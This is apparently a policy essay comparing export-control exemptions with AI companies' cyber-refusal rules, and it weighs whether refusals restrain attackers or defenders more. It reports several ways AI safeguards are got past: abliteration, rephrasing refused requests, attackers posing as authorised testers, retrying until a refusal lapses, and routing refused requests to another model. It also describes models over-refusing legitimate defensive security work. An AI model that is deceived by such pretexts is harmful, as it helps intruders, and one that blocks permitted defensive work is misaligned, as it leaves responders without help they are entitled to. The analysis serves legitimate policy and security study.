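| Request | 2017 exemption | ACE-style check | Anthropic's list |
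|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the attack log and list the exposed credentials | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Decode the captured payload | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Reproduce the exploit on a copy of the server | Explanation only | Allow | Block |
| Write a harmless imitation of the attack to test detection | Not covered | Allow | Probably block |
| Enter the attacker's server to see what was taken | Not covered | Refuse | Block |

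All three rules allow the first two requests because the responder is asking what has already happened. Hugging Face's investigators made similar requests in July and still ran into blocks, so a good written rule helps only if the classifier follows it.

The 2017 exemption covers knowledge but not tools, so a model following it could explain how an exploit gets past a server's protections but could not supply a program that launches the exploit. An exporter can partly avoid this problem by sending the captured exploit itself, because the Wassenaar members never controlled exploits. They could leave exploits uncontrolled because exporters were passing on code that already existed. An AI company can't do the same, because a model that treated exploits as uncontrolled would write new ones for anybody.

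ACE covers tools as well as knowledge, and the responder's employer owns the copy of the server, so the ACE-style check allows the request. Anthropic's list puts exploitation in the high-risk category regardless of who owns the target. Defense Access would probably give her the same result as ACE.

The imitation might be a small program that contacts one of the company's own machines every ten minutes and sends dummy data, to test whether the monitoring software raises an alarm. The exemption doesn't cover it because it is a tool, and perhaps also because she wants to catch the next intruder. Under export law, she probably wouldn't need the exemption, because the program isn't designed to avoid detection and so may not be on the control list. The ACE-style check allows it because she has authority over the network. Anthropic's list has no category for such a program, and a classifier could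 easily mistake it for command and control. Copying the original's disguise more closely makes the program a better test but also makes it more likely to be blocked.

None of the rules lets her enter the attacker's server, although her motive is still defensive. The exemption covers only exchanging information. Her purpose alone might have been enough under ACE if it did not ban unauthorised use. That ban is sensible because the attacker may have taken over the server from another victim. She could instead ask the hosting company to preserve a copy of it.

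The ACE-style check produces the most sensible results of the three, but only because the example includes the facts the check needs. An exporter can look up a customer before shipping, but a provider that sees only a typed message doesn't know who owns the server, so it would need something like verified access to apply the same check.

### What if the recipient is an AI model?

The 2017 exemption depends on who receives the information, and a conversation with a model involves two transfers. The responder sends material to the provider, then the provider sends an answer back.

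The exemption fits the first transfer badly. It covers information sent to individuals or organisations responsible for remediation. A model is neither an individual nor an organisation, and the company that runs it is not repairing the freight company's servers. On a strict reading, a responder in Germany who uploads her own detailed explanation of an exploit to an American provider may be exporting controlled technology to a recipient outside the exemption. She can upload the captured payload without this problem because it is not controlled.

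She could argue that the provider is helping with the repair, as an outside response firm would. She could also argue that nobody receives the knowledge if only software processes it, though this is weaker if the provider keeps the conversation and its staff may read it. The 2017 text doesn't settle the matter. Hinck noticed at the time that it defined the exempt activities as ways of sharing information but didn't explain how they applied to particular items.

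The exemption fits the model's answer much better, because the recipient is now the responder, whose job is to repair the damage. But the sender has to know that the recipient is a responder. A researcher who writes to a software maker's security address has chosen the recipient and knows what the address is for, while an AI company's model answers anyone who uses it. An AI company that adopted the exemption would therefore need some way to check users' jobs, a task the Wassenaar members could leave to the sender.

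### Where the comparison holds

Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, drew the comparison in a June 2026 article for Luta Security. She described the Amazon research that prompted the export order. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

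Moussouris argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, so nobody can take this ability out of a model without making the model worse at repair. In her view, the 2013 export controls had the same problem, because their broad wording covered vulnerability reports and incident response. Bratus and colleagues objected similarly in 2014, comparing the techniques the controls covered to a carpenter's saws and hammers. In both cases, a restriction aimed at attacks also affected basic research and ordinary engineering.

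More precise wording can reduce this problem. According to Lawfare, the other 2013 entry, on equipment for monitoring internet traffic, covered a narrow set of technologies and was widely accepted. That entry applied only to equipment with several features at once. Similarly, an AI company could block a request only if it showed several warning signs together, such as a live target, no sign that the user controls it, and a demand for a working payload. Like that entry, this narrower rule would miss more of what it was meant to stop.

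Intent is as hard to judge from a prompt as from a piece of software. Michael Aaron Cody, writing for the foreign-policy site FPIF, compares the June order with the Wassenaar controls and the American encryption controls of the 1990s. He concludes that nothing in a prompt distinguishes defence from attack. His main example is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers pretended to be a security company running authorised tests, and Claude Code carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations.

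That is true of many requests for a working exploit, but too strong for the log summary, which would help a victim far more than an attacker. Cody also argues that a law can't draw a distinction that the technology doesn't make, but the 2017 exemption treats the same exploit analysis differently depending on who receives it and what they are repairing.

The Wassenaar members exempted two specific activities. A researcher can tell whether she is reporting a flaw to someone who will fix it, but an official would struggle to verify her good intentions. AI companies have taken a similar approach. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had designed the safeguards on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, to separate harmful activity from bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorised testing.

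Naming the permitted activities also helps attackers choose a false claim, like that of the group that posed as security testers. Lying is riskier for an exporter than for a chatbot user, because officials can later ask the exporter what was sent and to whom, while a chatbot user with a false identity may leave them little to investigate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An export rule works mainly through the threat of punishment. The exporter decides whether an exemption applies, acts on that decision and may have to defend it later. Unclear wording therefore does harm by making exporters cautious, as when HP's lawyers pulled the company out of the Tokyo hacking contest. A classifier decides within seconds, and the responder can't overrule it even if she is sure that an exemption applies. She loses only an answer, though, and doesn't risk prosecution.

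*Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, raises a related problem with treating a model as an ordinary tool. Washington normally prosecutes people who misuse a tool and leaves the tool alone, but Fable itself assesses requests and refuses some of them. The 2017 exemption could be short because human exporters and officials would interpret it. An AI company would have to turn the same few words into thousands of training examples, including the awkward cases in the table.

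A provider can also correct its mistakes much faster than the Wassenaar members could. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. A provider could use its records to find responders its rule had blocked, then loosen the rule. The Wassenaar members took four years to add the exemptions, partly because all 41 governments had to agree, and the United States took another four to implement them. About two months after publishing the stricter rule, Anthropic let all Fable users search source code for flaws, and it needed no other company's consent to do so.

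Defenders face some drawbacks when each AI company sets its own rules. A company can tighten its rules as quickly as it can loosen them, without publishing a draft for comment, and its exemptions protect only its own users. Researchers who want a rule changed have to persuade each company separately.

The most important difference is that a model can make new tools. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes to the code before they reach users. The model GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. One attack, which could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords when the victim opened a web page, cost about $1,000 in computing.

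Mozilla's repairs are public, so export controls would not cover them. In 2017, turning such information into an exploit still took considerable skill, much of which GLM-5.3 can now supply. A rule that controls tools but not information therefore restrains less than it used to. For a model's answers, it is more useful to distinguish between explaining an attack and building one.

Models also fit poorly into the control list. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, governments can control an AI model as software or as technology, and can control unlisted items based on how they will be used or by whom. But the intrusion-software entry for tools covers only software "specially designed or modified" for the purpose, and a general-purpose model is not specially designed to write exploits, even if it writes them well. A version modified for hacking would come closer to fitting the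 entry. If its maker published the weights for anyone to copy, though, it would probably be exempt as public-domain software, as Metasploit is.

### Can attackers get the same help elsewhere?

That exemption would cover many of the models that attackers can most easily use. The foreign availability question from the Wassenaar debate therefore applies to refusals too, and there is now much better evidence on it.

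In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering and attacks on websites, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

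Other testers found similar gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that gap for GLM-5.3. Open-weight models may be closer in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a general ability score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier.

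A restriction can become obsolete within months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than five months after the Commerce Department had stopped foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although Moonshot had cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The models may still differ on harder work, since neither completed AISI's most difficult network.

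Cody considers the objection that American controls on chip-making equipment slowed China down. He replies that chips are heavy, come from a few manufacturers and are hard to smuggle in bulk, while a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is true of published weights but not of closed models, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable in June showed. Governments can enforce restrictions on closed models, but attackers can turn to open ones.

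### Models with their safeguards removed

Open-weight developers also train their models to refuse, but users can undo that training. One popular method, abliteration, alters the parameters that make a model decline requests. An NPR report (WYSU, 2026) put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

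These totals don't show how many of the models are good at hacking, or how many attackers use them. The altered versions of leading models matter most. In early October, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", but Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November. The site's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems. A model that never refuses may not have been designed for that. Philipp Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, describes the result as just "an answering machine". Hugging Face therefore has to decide what a product is designed for, much as licensing officials do.

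Attackers may not need an altered copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI had found much the same with earlier models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

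Attackers also don't have to own expensive hardware. According to Gizmodo, the Palo Alto start-up Abliteration sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, and advertises it for offensive work that other models refuse. The security-research group Cisco Talos concludes that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. It adds that state-backed groups did so after providers banned them, but gives no details. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about ordinary criminals, who could use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in.

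### What is a lead of several months worth?

Even a temporary restriction can be useful if defenders use the time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models, according to Fasano and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as a "defenders-first rationale". On a smaller scale, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

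How much defenders gain depends on how quickly repairs reach users. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a repair can help an attacker who has an open-weight model. In her July article for Luta Security, Moussouris argues that the flaws are the real danger and remain even when a model's safeguards make them harder to find. Her argument is stronger against refusing to look for flaws than against giving defenders access before others, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

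The best closed models can also be far more capable than open ones, even when the gap in months is small. In a joint British and American assessment in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a given flaw (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The espionage group's attempts to deceive Claude in 2025 suggest that some capable attackers also thought a closed model was worth the extra effort.

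Cost is a weaker reason to think refusals restrain attackers. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model has to set it up or find someone who sells access, but may then pay less. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 had made advanced hacking help much cheaper.

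The value of a refusal therefore depends heavily on the task. GLM 5.2 summarised logs and decoded hidden data for Hugging Face in July, so a provider that refuses a responder's requests for those tasks denies attackers almost nothing. Refusing to write an exploit restrains them more. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance for any one flaw could be much lower, because a model that fails on a difficult flaw will often fail again. A stronger closed model would save the attacker time on easy flaws and might be the only way to exploit the hardest ones.

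### Can defenders switch models too?

Open-weight models also reduce the harm that refusals do, because defenders can use them too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems like the one that helped his company could fend off millions of other attacks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

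Refusals can also delay defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can choose a permissive model before starting, while a victim may learn only in the middle of an incident that its usual model won't help. Cisco Talos suggests ways to prepare without buying specialised hardware. A company could rent computing from a provider that adds no refusals of its own, or install software that detects a refusal and automatically sends the request to another model. Companies in the same industry could also share the cost of a model, though a large attack might leave them all needing it at once.

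These arrangements would let the freight company's responder get her payload decoded on a Saturday if her employer had set them up beforehand. They would also weaken the case for restricting open-weight models. The think tank CEPA warns governments against discouraging the use of these models, and a responder whose main provider had just blocked her would have good reason to agree. But an open-weight fallback would work equally well for an intruder, because a developer can't decide who uses a model after publishing its weights.
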